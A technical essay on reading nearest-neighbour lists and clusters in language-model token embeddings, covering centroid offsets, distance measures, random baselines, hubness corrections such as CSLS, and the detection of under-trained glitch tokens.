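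If a name is split into several tokens, averaging their vectors is a poor way to find its neighbours, because the average stays close to the pieces. If a name has two pieces with perpendicular vectors of equal length, the average has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, with each. With three such pieces, the cosine is 0.58. Few real neighbours score that high in a model whose vectors are mostly perpendicular, so the list will contain the pieces, their spelling variants and little about the name. A better option is to look for another model whose tokenizer keeps the name whole. If there isn't one, the name's neighbours can't be found from an embedding matrix.

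Finally, one has to decide which tokens may appear as neighbours. McCormick leaves out word fragments. Korun keeps only whole words with known frequencies, which reduces GPT-2's 50,257 tokens to 30,932. These filters make lists easier to read, but they may remove usernames and scraps of web pages, which are sometimes the best clue to where a cluster came from. I would be wary of any analysis that reports only the filtered list.

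### Subtracting the centroid and measuring distance

GPT-J shows how much the common offset can distort cosines. Its centroid lies 1.718 from the origin, and a typical token lies about 1 from the centroid. Suppose two tokens are unrelated, so that their deviations from the centroid are perpendicular to each other and to the centroid. Their cosine is then

$$\frac{1.718^2}{1.718^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.75$$

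After subtracting the centroid, the same pair has a cosine of 0. A pair with a cosine of 0.5 after the subtraction would have had a raw cosine of 0.87, so raw cosines for unrelated and closely related pairs fall within a narrow range. A glitch token almost exactly at the centroid has a raw cosine of about 0.86 with every typical token, so it would rank above any real neighbour whose centred cosine is less than about 0.46.

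Subtracting the centroid matters much less in several newer models. *LLaCO* (2026) reports the mean cosine between 4,096 randomly drawn tokens per model and all other eligible tokens, using the input matrices of eight models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Without any subtraction, the mean ranged from 0.016 to 0.030. The mean cosine is roughly the squared length of the average direction, so the common offset in these models is only 13% to 17% as long as a typical vector, compared with about 52% in GPT-2 small, where the mean cosine is 0.268. The subtraction takes almost no compute, so it still makes sense to do it and see whether the list changes. Any neighbour that drops out was in the raw list because of the offset.

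Cosine, dot product and Euclidean distance would all give the same ranking if every vector had the same length. For unequal lengths they differ:

$$u\cdot v = \|u\|\,\|v\|\cos(u,v), \qquad \|u-v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2\,u\cdot v$$

The dot product favours long vectors. In GPT-2 small, tokens lie between 1.53 and 5.57 from the centroid, with a mean of 3.39, according to lists published by Rumbelow and Watkins. At the same cosine, the furthest token would score 3.6 times as high as the nearest. Euclidean distance favours short vectors. A token 1.53 from the centroid and unrelated to a typical token is 3.72 away from it, about as far as another typical token with a cosine of 0.4. Subtracting the centroid does not remove this bias, because shifting both points equally leaves the distance between them unchanged.

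Cosine also suits the way the network uses embeddings. Joseph Miller, replying to *Mapping the semantic void*, pointed out that the model normalises its state before each use, which removes the overall length. An embedding's length still matters a little, because it affects how much weight the token has relative to what later layers add. Even so, centred cosine is the best default for finding clusters, with Euclidean distance as a second check for under-trained tokens.

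### How far down the list to read

A small model trained on a known text shows roughly how quickly neighbour lists deteriorate. Tzach, Gross and colleagues trained a six-layer version of BERT on Wikipedia alone for *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning* (2025). BERT learns by predicting hidden words. This version has 30,522 tokens, each with a 768-dimensional embedding, and the cosines between these embeddings centre on 0.45.

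The nearest neighbours of *small* are *large* (0.71), *smaller* (0.64) and *tiny* (0.62). The number 259 is eighth (0.49) and 255 is ninth, ahead of *smallest*. The cosines for both numbers are barely above the model's average, so their appearance in the list is not evidence about *small*. For *electricity*, the first four neighbours are *electrical*, *electrified*, *electrically* and *electrification*, while *waterfalls*, *sugarcane* and *outlawed* appear a little further down. A fixed cut-off such as the top 20 would include all of these. It is safer to find the point where the cosines stop falling quickly and ignore the neighbours after it.

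The list for *diego* is more relevant to clusters of names. It starts with *francisco* (0.65) and *bernardino* (0.63). All three words follow *San* in the names of Californian cities, which probably explains their closeness better than their use as Spanish first names does. The third neighbour (0.59) is a filler token that developers use to pad short inputs. The Spanish names *mateo* and *pablo* come next, and the rest of the top ten are mostly Chinese and Japanese characters, which English text rarely contains. The filler token and these characters are probably under-trained. A reader who saw all ten neighbours might dismiss the list as noise, despite the clear pattern in the first two.

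A word with two uses can also produce a list that looks stranger than it is. The first three neighbours of *may* are *june*, *april* and *might*. The month and the verb share one vector in this lower-case vocabulary, so the vector has to be close to both month names and modal verbs. The words *june* and *might* are unrelated, and searching for text that connects them would waste time. The same can happen with a surname that is also a town or a common noun.

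*Shared Global and Local Geometry* proposes measuring how coherent a token's surroundings are by applying principal component analysis to its 1,200 nearest neighbours. This analysis finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The token's intrinsic dimension is the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variation. For random vectors, measured using their nearest tokens in GPT-2 Medium, the intrinsic dimension averaged 605, with a spread of 7.3.

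| Token | Intrinsic dimension | Some of its nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 508 | 57, 58, 54, 55 |
| police | 577 | Police, cops, Officers, NYPD |
| Nissan | 599 | Mazda, Hyundai, Toyota, Honda |
| Pharma | 613 | Pharmaceutical, Medic, Drug, Doctors |
| Z | 616 | ze, zag, zig, zipper |
| acial | 626 | racial, acebook, aces, ancial |
| oit | 635 | mathemat, theless, FontSize, CVE |

Tokens with low dimension have neighbours related in meaning. At higher dimensions the neighbours tend to share spelling instead, and at the highest the lists are hard to explain. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* takes its examples from a random sample and presents the pattern as a rough one. Dimension doesn't work as a test for individual clusters. *Nissan* has a coherent list of car makers as neighbours, but its dimension is within one standard deviation of the random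 baseline, and *Pharma* is above the baseline even though its neighbours are clearly related. This is probably because the neighbourhood contains 1,200 tokens, or 2.4% of the vocabulary, so a dozen car makers hardly affect the result.

### Clustering the whole vocabulary

One can also sort the entire vocabulary into groups instead of starting from one token. K-means, the usual algorithm, begins with $k$ provisional centres. It assigns every token to the nearest centre by Euclidean distance, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Every token ends up in a group, even if it has no close neighbours.

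The number of groups, $k$, determines what kind of cluster the algorithm can find. Korun used 40 groups, which average 773 words each for GPT-2. Groups of that size can show broad divisions of meaning, but a cluster of five surnames would be hidden in a large group of names. To get groups of about ten tokens from GPT-2's full vocabulary, $k$ would have to be around 5,000.

The odd tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins found near the centres of their k-means clusters rarely belonged to those clusters. A short calculation explains how this can happen. Measure everything from the overall centroid and suppose that each ordinary token is at distance 1, as in GPT-J. If the members of a large group have an average cosine of $\rho$ with one another, then

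$$\|\mu\|^2 \approx \rho, \qquad \text{average of } \|x-\mu\|^2 \approx 1-\rho$$

where $\mu$ is the group's centre and $x$ is a member. A glitch token at the overall centroid is at a squared distance of only $\rho$ from $\mu$. Whenever $\rho$ is below 0.5, it is closer to the group's centre than a typical member is. It still doesn't join the group, because some other group has a centre even nearer to the overall centroid. The tokens nearest to a k-means centre are therefore a poor summary of the group, and it is better to list actual members.

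This account depends on where the odd tokens lie. Rumbelow and Watkins found that in GPT-2 XL they were among the tokens furthest from the centroid, while the tokens nearest to it were common words such as " It" and " That". By the same calculation, those common words should sometimes appear near the centres of unrelated groups in that model.

Tzach and colleagues used a different method on their Wikipedia model. They linked two tokens only if each was among the other's closest few neighbours, and counted each connected set of tokens as a cluster. With four neighbours per token, the largest clusters had 695, 693 and 396 members and mixed words like *attack*, *unable* and *similar*. With three neighbours, the largest cluster had 164 members, but one cluster still contained *feelings*, *topographic* and *financing*. With two, the largest had 44, and the twelve months were split across several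 clusters. Each link can be reasonable even when the chain drifts from one meaning to another, so anyone who finds two unrelated words in such a cluster should check the cosine similarity between them before looking for an explanation.

The clusters were more coherent when the researchers built them from the model's mistakes instead of its embeddings. They altered words in test passages, mostly by hiding them, counted which wrong words the model supplied, and linked pairs that it confused in both directions. This produced a cluster of all twelve months (plus *can*, which was linked to *may*) and one of mainly Russian names. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers first removed poorly learned tokens from the table of mistakes. But if the model confuses two names in real sentences, that is more direct evidence that they fit the same contexts than the angle between their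 vectors is.

### What random vectors produce

The simplest test against chance asks how close the nearest of $V$ tokens would be if all directions were random. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has mean 0 and variance $1/d$, and its distribution is close to a normal curve. The probability that it exceeds $t$ is therefore at most about $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $V$ tokens, the expected number above $t$ is about $V e^{-dt^2/2}$. Setting this to 1 and solving for $t$ gives the approximate largest cosine:

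$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln V}{d}}$$

For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, $2\ln V$ is 21.65. Searching the whole matrix for the closest pair takes about $V^2/2$ comparisons instead of $V$, so the threshold is higher.

| Dimensions | Nearest token to one random vector | Closest pair in a random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (GPT-2 small) | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 1,280 (GPT-2 Large) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 4,096 (GPT-J) | 0.07 | 0.10 |

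The formula leaves out a factor that makes large cosines slightly rarer, so the typical maximum is about 10% lower than the formula gives. A centred cosine of 0.4 in any of these models is far higher than independent random directions would produce.

But real embeddings are spread unevenly over their dimensions, which makes high cosines more common. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 1,024 dimensions, about 600 directions accounted for 95% of the variation around a random vector. With $d = 600$, the threshold rises from 0.15 to 0.19, and if the variation were concentrated in 100 directions, it would be 0.47. A stricter baseline is a matrix of random vectors with the same average and covariance as the real embedding matrix. This keeps the uneven spread but removes any finer grouping of particular tokens. If a pair of surnames is no closer than the nearest pairs in the random matrix, the cluster needs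 no further explanation.

A token's nearest neighbours can seem to share a theme even when the starting point is a random vector. After Rumbelow and Watkins published their results, Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, drew random vectors in GPT-2 Large's embedding space and listed the ten tokens with the highest cosine similarity to each. He estimated that in perhaps 20% of the lists, many of the tokens had something in common. One list, for example, contained many third-person present-tense verbs. The test was informal, and one person judged the lists knowing that they came from random vectors, so the 20% is only a rough guide.

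The verbs in Marks's list are related to one another, but the list cannot show that they are related to the vector he started from. A random vector that happens to point slightly towards a tight group will have several of that group's members as neighbours. Similarly, if a surname's neighbours are all kitchen utensils, the utensils may form a good cluster to which the surname does not belong.

One can check this by comparing the neighbours with each other. If two tokens each have a cosine of $a$ with the starting vector and nothing else in common, the cosine between them is $a^2$. For a random vector in GPT-2 Large, $a$ is at most about 0.13, so $a^2$ is below 0.02. Marks found a cosine of 0.06 between " female" and " alt", two tokens from one of the jumbled lists. For two neighbours that each have a cosine of 0.6 with a surname, $a^2$ is 0.36. If the cosine between them is much higher than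 that, they share something beyond their link to the surname. If every pair in the group, including those with the surname, has about the same cosine, the case for a single cluster is stronger.

*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests a different null hypothesis, that the space around each token is fairly flat and smooth. The test is informative only when it rejects this hypothesis, which shows that something is irregular around that token. An irregular neighbourhood may be a good reason to look closer, but the test doesn't show which of the neighbours belong together or why.

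### Shells that any random cloud would have

Chance can also produce patterns in distances that look like effects of training. *Mapping the semantic void* originally described GPT-J's tokens as occupying the intersection of two "hyperspherical shells", one of radius 2 around the origin and one of radius 1 around the centroid. The post suggested picturing this as a ring-shaped region, and its author, Matthew Watkins, found it striking that nearly all tokens were in such narrow bands.

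Dmitry Vaintrob replied that random points would do the same. Take points from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The squared distance from a point $x$ to any fixed location $p$ is a sum of $d$ independent terms, and the random variations in such a sum mostly cancel out:

$$\|x-p\|^2 \approx d\sigma^2 + \|\mu-p\|^2$$

The distance to $\mu$ varies by only about $1/\sqrt{2d}$ of its size, which is 1.1% in 4,096 dimensions. Every choice of $p$ gives a thin shell with its own radius, so the two shells that Watkins noticed aren't special. A commenter called leogao demonstrated this with 10,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions, centred at 3 in every coordinate. The points formed a shell of radius 100 around the origin. By the formula, they also form a shell of radius about 32 around their own centre.

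The formula fits GPT-J well. Tokens there are typically a distance of 1 from the centroid, and the centroid is 1.718 from the origin, so the formula predicts that tokens are 1.99 from the origin. The observed mean is about 2. Watkins conceded that training did not cause the shells. The narrow spread of distances between pairs of tokens, which the post had interpreted as a kind of repulsion, has the same explanation.

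Vaintrob was rightly surprised by the size of the offset, because the average of 50,257 independent random vectors of length 1 would have a length of only about 0.004. He also found the tokens near the centroid interesting. A normal distribution in 4,096 dimensions would have practically no tokens beyond 1.1 times the mean distance, while GPT-J has about 500. A random cloud therefore accounts for the shells but not for the offset or the outliers.

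### Allowing for the search

Many spurious clusters are noticed because someone searched for them, and the more neighbour lists that person searched, the less surprising a cluster is. At the usual 5% level, testing each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would produce about 2,500 false positives. The simplest correction is to divide 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold for each token to about one in a million. If the person reporting a cluster can't say how many lists they looked through, it is prudent to assume they searched the whole vocabulary.

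The choice of comparison group matters as much as the threshold. If we compare a surname's five unexpected neighbours with thousands of random sets of five surnames, the neighbours will almost always be closer to it, because the search selected them for being close. A fair comparison is to find the five nearest neighbours of other surnames with similar frequency and origin, then check whether the first surname's neighbours are unusually close by that standard.

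Testing a second model can replace much of this correction. We can choose the cluster in the first model, write down its members, and then test only that group in a model from another developer. Because this is a single test, the ordinary 5% significance level applies. The second model may have learned from much of the same web text. The test can still rule out an accident of training, but it can't show which text was responsible for the cluster.

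Judgements of meaning need a similar check, because someone who knows that a list came from a real token will try harder to find a theme. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025), the researchers clustered static token embeddings, inspected the clusters by hand, and then tested whether the arrangement of the clusters was sensitive to psycholinguistic measures. The test is more convincing than the inspection because the measures don't depend on what the researchers saw in the clusters. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* likewise compares embeddings from Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 with human ratings of 301 words on 28 scales.

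No such ratings exist for a handful of surnames, so one has to collect judgements blind. A simple way is to show people five members of the cluster and one outsider of similar frequency, in random order, and ask them to pick the outsider. Someone guessing would be right one time in six. If ten people all guessed, the probability that at least six would be right is about 0.2%.

People may fail the test on a spurious cluster even though the cluster is real, because by definition the ordinary meanings of its words do not explain it. In that case, the test should be of the proposed explanation. If someone suggests that all the names come from one television series, a person who knows the series but has not seen the cluster should be able to separate its members from similar names.

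### Other seeds and other samples of text

Even a clear cluster may depend on details of a single training run. *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2018) measured how much neighbour lists change when word embeddings are retrained on nearly the same text. The study used six collections, including court opinions, newspaper articles and Reddit posts, and four methods, including word2vec. For each combination, Antoniak and Mimno trained 50 models in each of three ways. The first kept the documents in a fixed order, so that only the algorithm's randomness varied. The second shuffled the documents. The third used bootstrap samples, which are made by drawing as many documents as the original collection contains and putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all.

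The bootstrap samples consistently produced more variation than the other two. In opinions from one American appeals court, no word was among the ten nearest neighbours of *pregnancy* in all seven runs that the paper prints. The first list included *viability*, *fetus* and *abortion*, which suggested a court concerned with abortion, while the fifth included *incarceration*, *visit* and *birthday*. Lists for *evolution*, from a science forum on Reddit, were steadier. *Selection* was on all seven, but *human* and *humans* were missing from the first and near the top of the third. Some pairs of top-ten lists for the same word had no words in common.

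Names are particularly prone to this kind of variation. Antoniak and Mimno give the example of a defendant's name, which may occur dozens of times in one opinion and nowhere else. A bootstrap sample leaves out any given document about 37% of the time, and every occurrence of such a name is lost with it. If a cluster of names depends on one document, it should disappear in roughly 37% of the runs. Antoniak and Mimno advise averaging similarities over many bootstrap samples and reporting how much they vary.

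The bootstrap can't detect when a cluster comes from repeated text, so the researchers removed duplicate documents first. If a page occurs 1,000 times, a bootstrap sample will also contain it roughly 1,000 times, and the cluster it causes will look completely stable. Testing whether copies are responsible requires grouping them and including or leaving out each group as a whole.

Retraining a large language model 50 times to check one cluster is impractical. The instability may well be smaller in models trained on far more text, since the collections in this study were small by design, the largest having about 330,000 short posts, and variation was greater in the smaller ones. But if a few documents account for most of a rare surname's occurrences, its neighbours in a huge corpus can be about as unstable as those of a common word in a small one.

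Comparing models that started from different random initialisations is more informative than rerunning k-means with different starting centres. Rumbelow and Watkins found many of their clusters robust to such reruns, but these test only the clustering algorithm, since the embeddings stay the same. Models of different sizes from one family do not always have independent initialisations. According to Meta's announcement of Llama 3.2, the company made the 1B and 3B models by pruning the 8B model and built the 11B model on it, so agreement among these four is weak evidence. The four sizes of GPT-2 are a better test because OpenAI trained them separately. Most tokens had similar local neighbourhoods across those sizes, which suggests that many clusters would form again from a new initialisation. In the Llama 3 comparison, some tokens' neighbourhoods did not agree at all, and *Shared Global and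 Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* suggests that these may be under-trained tokens still at their random starting values.

Another option is to train small models for the purpose. Tzach and colleagues retrained their BERT on 90,000 paragraphs, about 1.5% of Wikipedia, and found that its mistakes formed clusters similar to those it produced when trained on the full text, including the months and the compass directions. They compared the clusters by eye, and the months and compass directions are frequent words. A random 1.5% of the corpus would contain too few examples of a surname, so the sample would have to include every document that mentions it, along with enough other text for the model to learn ordinary English.

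## How to filter out tokens that are close to everything

Some tokens appear in the neighbour lists of almost any token. Rumbelow and Watkins found them while studying GPT-3's replies to glitch tokens. They estimate that about 15% of the replies contained " newcom", a fragment of *newcomer*, and a smaller share contained *slaught* or *senal* (from *slaughter* and *arsenal*). GPT-3's embeddings were not public, so they listed the tokens nearest to these fragments in GPT-2 and GPT-J. The lists were full of glitch tokens, but almost all the other tokens they tried had similar lists, so closeness to glitch tokens did not seem to explain why these fragments appeared in the replies.

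A commenter, justin_dan, replied that this is a known effect called hubness. As the number of dimensions grows, a few items can fill a growing share of other items' neighbour lists, and these items tend to be close to the centroid. So if a glitch token is in a surname's list but also in thousands of others, its presence is no evidence about the surname.

### Counting appearances

*Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) measures hubness with the k-occurrence count $N_k(x)$, the number of other tokens that have token $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. Each token's list of neighbours has exactly $k$ entries, so the average of $N_k$ is always $k$. With $k = 10$, a token that appears in 5,000 lists fills entries that would otherwise have gone to other tokens, many of which appear in no list.

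The skewness of these counts shows how unequal they are across the whole vocabulary:

$$S_{N_k} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(N_k-\mu)^3\big]}{\sigma^3}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $N_k$. Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and gives large deviations much more weight. The skewness is zero if the counts are spread symmetrically around $k$, and it is large and positive if a few tokens have enormous counts.

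Radovanović and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from a normal distribution, found each point's five nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, and counted how often each point appeared among the other points' neighbours. The skewness of these counts was 0.118 in 3 dimensions, 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100. The rank correlation between a point's count and its distance from the mean was −0.05 in 3 dimensions and −0.87 in 100, so in 100 dimensions the hubs (the points with the highest counts) were those nearest the mean.

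A token at the centroid appears in many nearest-neighbour lists because it is closer to most tokens than they are to each other. Suppose that ordinary tokens lie at distance 1 from the centroid, as they roughly do in GPT-J. The squared distance between two of them with a centred cosine of $\rho$ is then $2-2\rho$, while the squared distance from either one to a token at the centroid is 1. The central token is therefore nearer to a given token than any neighbour whose centred cosine with it is below 0.5. In 3 dimensions, every token has plenty of neighbours above 0.5 by chance, but in hundreds of dimensions only real relations produce such cosines. A token with fewer than ten neighbours above 0.5 therefore has the central token among its ten nearest.

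*Hubs in Space* reports that cosine distance did not produce hubs among normally distributed points centred on the origin, which is another reason to prefer centred cosine. But real data form groups. Across 50 real data sets, hubs were mostly closer to the centre of their own group than their closeness to the overall mean would explain, so subtracting a single centroid cannot remove these hubs.

### Useful hubs and junk hubs

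Hubs are not always a fault. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) looked for hubs in five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, starting with the comparison a model makes when it predicts text. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three text collections and treated the ten most probable next tokens as a passage's neighbours. A token counted as a hub if it was a neighbour of at least 100 passages. Each model had about 500 hubs, led by the line break, the comma, *the* and *and*.

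These hubs reflect how often words occur in the kind of text the model is continuing. For the model Pythia, the hubs' counts on a sample of web and other text had a rank correlation of 0.71 with token frequencies in that sample, but only 0.25 with token frequencies in a collection of books. When Pythia's top prediction on that sample was a hub, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other predictions. Removing these hubs would make the model's predictions worse.

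Nielsen and colleagues found very different hubs when they compared tokens with each other, using the rows of the unembedding matrix. Pythia's top hubs were long runs of spaces, and OPT's included the padding token and a filler entry called "madeupword0000". OLMo's were word fragments such as *glimp* and *taxp*. The hubs' counts did not correlate with frequency, and most of Pythia's hubs never occurred in the text sample.

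The table gives the number of tokens with $N_{10}$ of at least 100 and their share of all places in the neighbour lists. The shares follow from the hubs' average counts and the approximate size of each vocabulary.

| Model | Hubs, Euclidean distance | Share of places | Hubs, cosine | Share of places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 121 | 70% | 131 | 17% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 219 | 67% | 213 | 8% |
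| Llama-3-8B | 154 | 63% | 157 | 23% |
| OLMo-7B | 182 | 57% | 2 | under 0.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 92 | 48% | 42 | 23% |

With Euclidean distance, between 92 and 219 tokens, called hubs, fill roughly half to two thirds of the places in the nearest-neighbour lists of every model. One token in Llama 3 is among the ten nearest neighbours of 75,630 others, more than half of the vocabulary. Cosine similarity reduces the share of places that go to hubs in all five models and almost eliminates it in OLMo, but in Llama 3 and Mistral hubs still fill nearly a quarter of the places. These cosines were calculated without centring the embeddings, so the figures do not show how much centring would help.

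The number of dimensions cannot fully explain hubs, because hubs appear during training while the number of dimensions stays fixed. Measured by cosine, Pythia's unembedding matrix had no hubs after 512, 4,000 or 16,000 training steps, 8 after 64,000, and 213 when training ended at 143,000. The gradual drift of tokens that are never the correct next token could produce this pattern, though Nielsen and colleagues did not test the cause. They recommend correcting for hubs when comparing vocabulary items, and expect the input matrix to behave similarly.

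### Removing tokens from the list

The simplest filter is a stop list, a fixed list of frequent tokens, such as *the* and *of*, to delete from every result. It suits searches that compare a model's state with the vocabulary, because frequent tokens are the hubs there. It does little for lists of a token's neighbours in the embedding matrix, where most hubs are rare tokens. A stop list that ignores capitals can also remove names such as *Will*, *Mark* and *May* from a cluster of first names, because they are also common words.

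A cut-off on $N_k$ removes the hubs themselves, whatever their frequency. Nielsen and colleagues use a threshold of 100 for $k = 10$, which is ten times the average count, and report informally that their conclusions did not depend on the exact values. A random sample of the neighbour lists is enough to find the largest hubs. Pythia's 219 Euclidean hubs have an average count of 1,543, so a hub with that count would appear about 60 times in the lists of 2,000 randomly chosen tokens, while a token with an average count would probably not appear at all.

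Filtering by count can also remove tokens that have a high count for a good reason. A common first name near the middle of a large group of first names may be in several hundred neighbour lists, all belonging to other names, and be a sensible neighbour in each. One can distinguish such names from uninformative tokens by checking which kinds of tokens the lists belong to. An uninformative token appears equally often in the lists of names, verbs and punctuation.

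Another option is to keep only mutual neighbours, tokens that are in each other's lists, as Tzach and colleagues did when they built clusters. This is very effective against hubs because a hub's own list has only $k$ places. In Llama 3, the most frequent neighbour by cosine appears in 9,633 lists of ten. At most ten of those appearances can be mutual, so the rule removes at least 9,623 of them.

But requiring two tokens to be in each other's lists of $k$ nearest neighbours also removes real relations that run one way. For example, a rare surname's nearest neighbour may be a common surname that has ten closer neighbours of its own. With $k = 10$, the rule removes the common surname from the rare one's list, even though it is the best available clue to how the model treats the rare surname. The rule also fails to break up groups of glitch tokens, because they are often in one another's lists.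 It should therefore serve as a second view of the data, with a larger $k$ for rare tokens.

With a fixed cut-off on similarity, a token doesn't need to have ten neighbours. In the calculation for GPT-J, a token at the centroid is at distance 1 from every ordinary token, while two tokens with a centred cosine of 0.6 are 0.89 apart. A distance limit of 0.95 would keep the pair and exclude the central token. Many tokens would then have no neighbours, which is more accurate than listing ten hubs for each. However, the limit would also remove weak clusters.

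### Correcting the similarity measure

One can also change the ranking instead of deleting tokens. The first correction to try is subtracting the centroid from each vector. This works well for glitch tokens near the centroid, because it leaves them with very short vectors. The cosine then depends on the direction of that short vector, which shouldn't generally point towards most of the vocabulary. It can still be close to a few tokens by accident, so a neighbour whose centred vector is unusually short is suspect.

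Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, go further. They found that after subtracting the mean, word vectors still varied mostly along a few directions, and that the strongest of these largely encoded how frequent a word is. Their method applies principal component analysis to the centred vectors $\tilde v$, takes the top $D$ directions $u_1,\dots,u_D$, and removes each vector's component along them:

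$$v' = \tilde v - \sum_{i=1}^{D} (u_i\cdot\tilde v)\,u_i$$

As a rule of thumb, $D$ is about one hundredth of the number of dimensions. For their 300-dimensional vectors, they removed three directions from word2vec and two from GloVe, another program that learns one vector per word. On a test of sorting words into categories, word2vec's accuracy rose from 72% to 82%, while GloVe's stayed at 87%. Agreement with human similarity ratings improved in 13 of 14 comparisons, usually by a few points, and fell from 77.0 to 74.4 in the other.

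The rule would remove about 8 directions from GPT-2 small and 41 from a model with 4,096 dimensions, but Mu and Viswanath did not test it on language models. In a language model, a leading direction might separate names from other words, or prose from computer code, and removing the latter would make it harder to see that a cluster consists of code fragments. Removing directions may also break up a group of rare names that do occur in the same contexts, if they are close partly because of a direction that rare tokens share. It helps to remove one direction at a time and note when the cluster changes. If the cluster disappears at the third direction, the tokens at the two ends of that direction will usually show what it encoded.

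A third approach judges each candidate by how close it is to its own neighbours. Nielsen and colleagues list eleven published corrections for hubs, among them Cross-domain Similarity Local Scaling (CSLS), which Lample and colleagues introduced in 2018 for translating words between languages. Within one vocabulary, the score for tokens $x$ and $y$ is

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(x,y) = 2\cos(x,y) - r(x) - r(y)$$

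where $r$ is a token's mean cosine with its own $k$ nearest neighbours. A hub is close to many tokens, so it usually has a high $r$ and loses more of its score.

Suppose a surname has $r(x) = 0.40$. A hub has a cosine of 0.60 with it and $r = 0.55$, while a more specific neighbour has a cosine of 0.50 and $r = 0.30$. By cosine the hub ranks first. Their CSLS scores are

$$2(0.60) - 0.40 - 0.55 = 0.25, \qquad 2(0.50) - 0.40 - 0.30 = 0.30$$

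and the order reverses. The surname's own $r(x)$ is the same in both sums, so it has no influence on the order within one list. It matters only when one compares scores between lists, for example to find the most unusual pairs in the whole vocabulary.

CSLS can hide a cluster in that kind of search. For example, five surnames might all have cosines of 0.6 with each other and about 0.2 with their next-nearest tokens. With $k = 4$, each surname's nearest neighbours are the other four, so $r$ is 0.6 and every pair in the cluster scores $1.2 - 0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. Two unrelated tokens with a cosine of 0.2 and an $r$ of 0.2 each also score 0. With $k = 10$, the average includes six weaker neighbours, which lowers $r$ to 0.36, so the pairs in the cluster score 0.48 and stand out again. $k$ should therefore be at least twice the size of the cluster one hopes to find.

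### Detecting under-trained tokens

Under-trained tokens need a separate check because some are not hubs, and because they tend to gather in one region whatever their meaning. Land and Bartolo first use the tokenizer to convert each token to text and back. If a different token comes out, they mark the original as unreachable, since ordinary text would never produce it. They also set aside tokens that contain only part of a character. Neither kind provides evidence about word use, so both can be removed from a neighbour list without losing useful information.

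Land and Bartolo then score the remaining tokens. If the model has separate input and output matrices, they use the length of each token's row in the input matrix. If the model has tied embeddings, they use each token's closeness to the average unused token. The unused tokens can be placeholder entries or the byte values from 245 to 255, which never occur in valid UTF-8, the usual text encoding. The length test depends on how the developers applied weight decay. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay on its embeddings, so Land and Bartolo had to score its tokens by the output matrix.

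Finally, they ask the model to repeat the highest-ranked 2% of tokens, using three prompts, one of which shows a device repeatedly copying its input. To see how many tokens the 2% limit misses, they ran the prompts on 49,575 tokens of OLMo v1.7. The model failed to repeat 191 of them, and 175 of those were in the top 2%. The limit is too strict for some other models. Qwen1.5 32B failed to repeat 2,450 of its 2,966 candidates, so there are almost certainly more below the cut, and it makes sense to continue testing that vocabulary until failures become rare.

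Filtering by the scores alone is risky because they follow training frequency, so a rare but properly trained surname also scores worse than a common word. A generous threshold would remove the names whose vectors depend on a few documents. The prompts reduce this risk, because a model that can repeat a name has learned something about it. Correcting the vectors first makes little difference to detection. Land and Bartolo tested this on seven models. In GPT-2 Medium, they found 49 tokens whether they used the plain vectors, centred them or removed the first principal component. In Gemma 2B, the counts were 3,161, 3,310 and 2,889, respectively.

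Later detectors rely on different evidence. GlitchHunter links tokens into a graph of embeddings and looks for clusters of glitch tokens, which it then tests. That is awkward for someone studying clusters, since being in a cluster is part of what makes a token suspect. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search by the model's uncertainty instead. They ask the model to repeat a token $t$ and compute the entropy of its prediction:

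$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} P(v)\log P(v)$$

Here $P(v)$ is the model's probability that $v$ is the next token. The entropy is close to zero when nearly all the probability is on one token, and $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, when the probability is spread evenly over 100 tokens.

GlitchMiner searches the embedding space for candidates but identifies glitch tokens by testing the model's behavior. At each step, it uses gradients to estimate the entropy of the 32 tokens nearest to its current position, tests the eight with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest entropy. It counts a token as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it under three different prompts. In Wu and colleagues' own comparison on ten models, it found an average of 612 glitch tokens in its first 1,000 tests, about 10% more than the better of two earlier methods.

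### Why distance to the centroid is not enough

Filtering tokens by their distance from the centroid would be much quicker, but the same rule wouldn't work for every model. Rumbelow and Watkins measured this distance for 133 glitch tokens in three models. The tokens tended to be close to the centroid in GPT-2 small and GPT-J but far from it in GPT-2 XL. Deleting every token close to the centroid would therefore remove common words from GPT-2 XL and leave the glitch tokens in place, while deleting the most distant tokens would fail in the other two models.

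Distance from the centroid also misses some tokens that are close to everything by raw cosine. For example, a token's vector may point in the same direction as the centroid but be twice as long. Its cosine with every other token is then the same as the centroid's, even though its straight-line distance from the centroid may be large. Counting appearances with $N_k$ would catch it.

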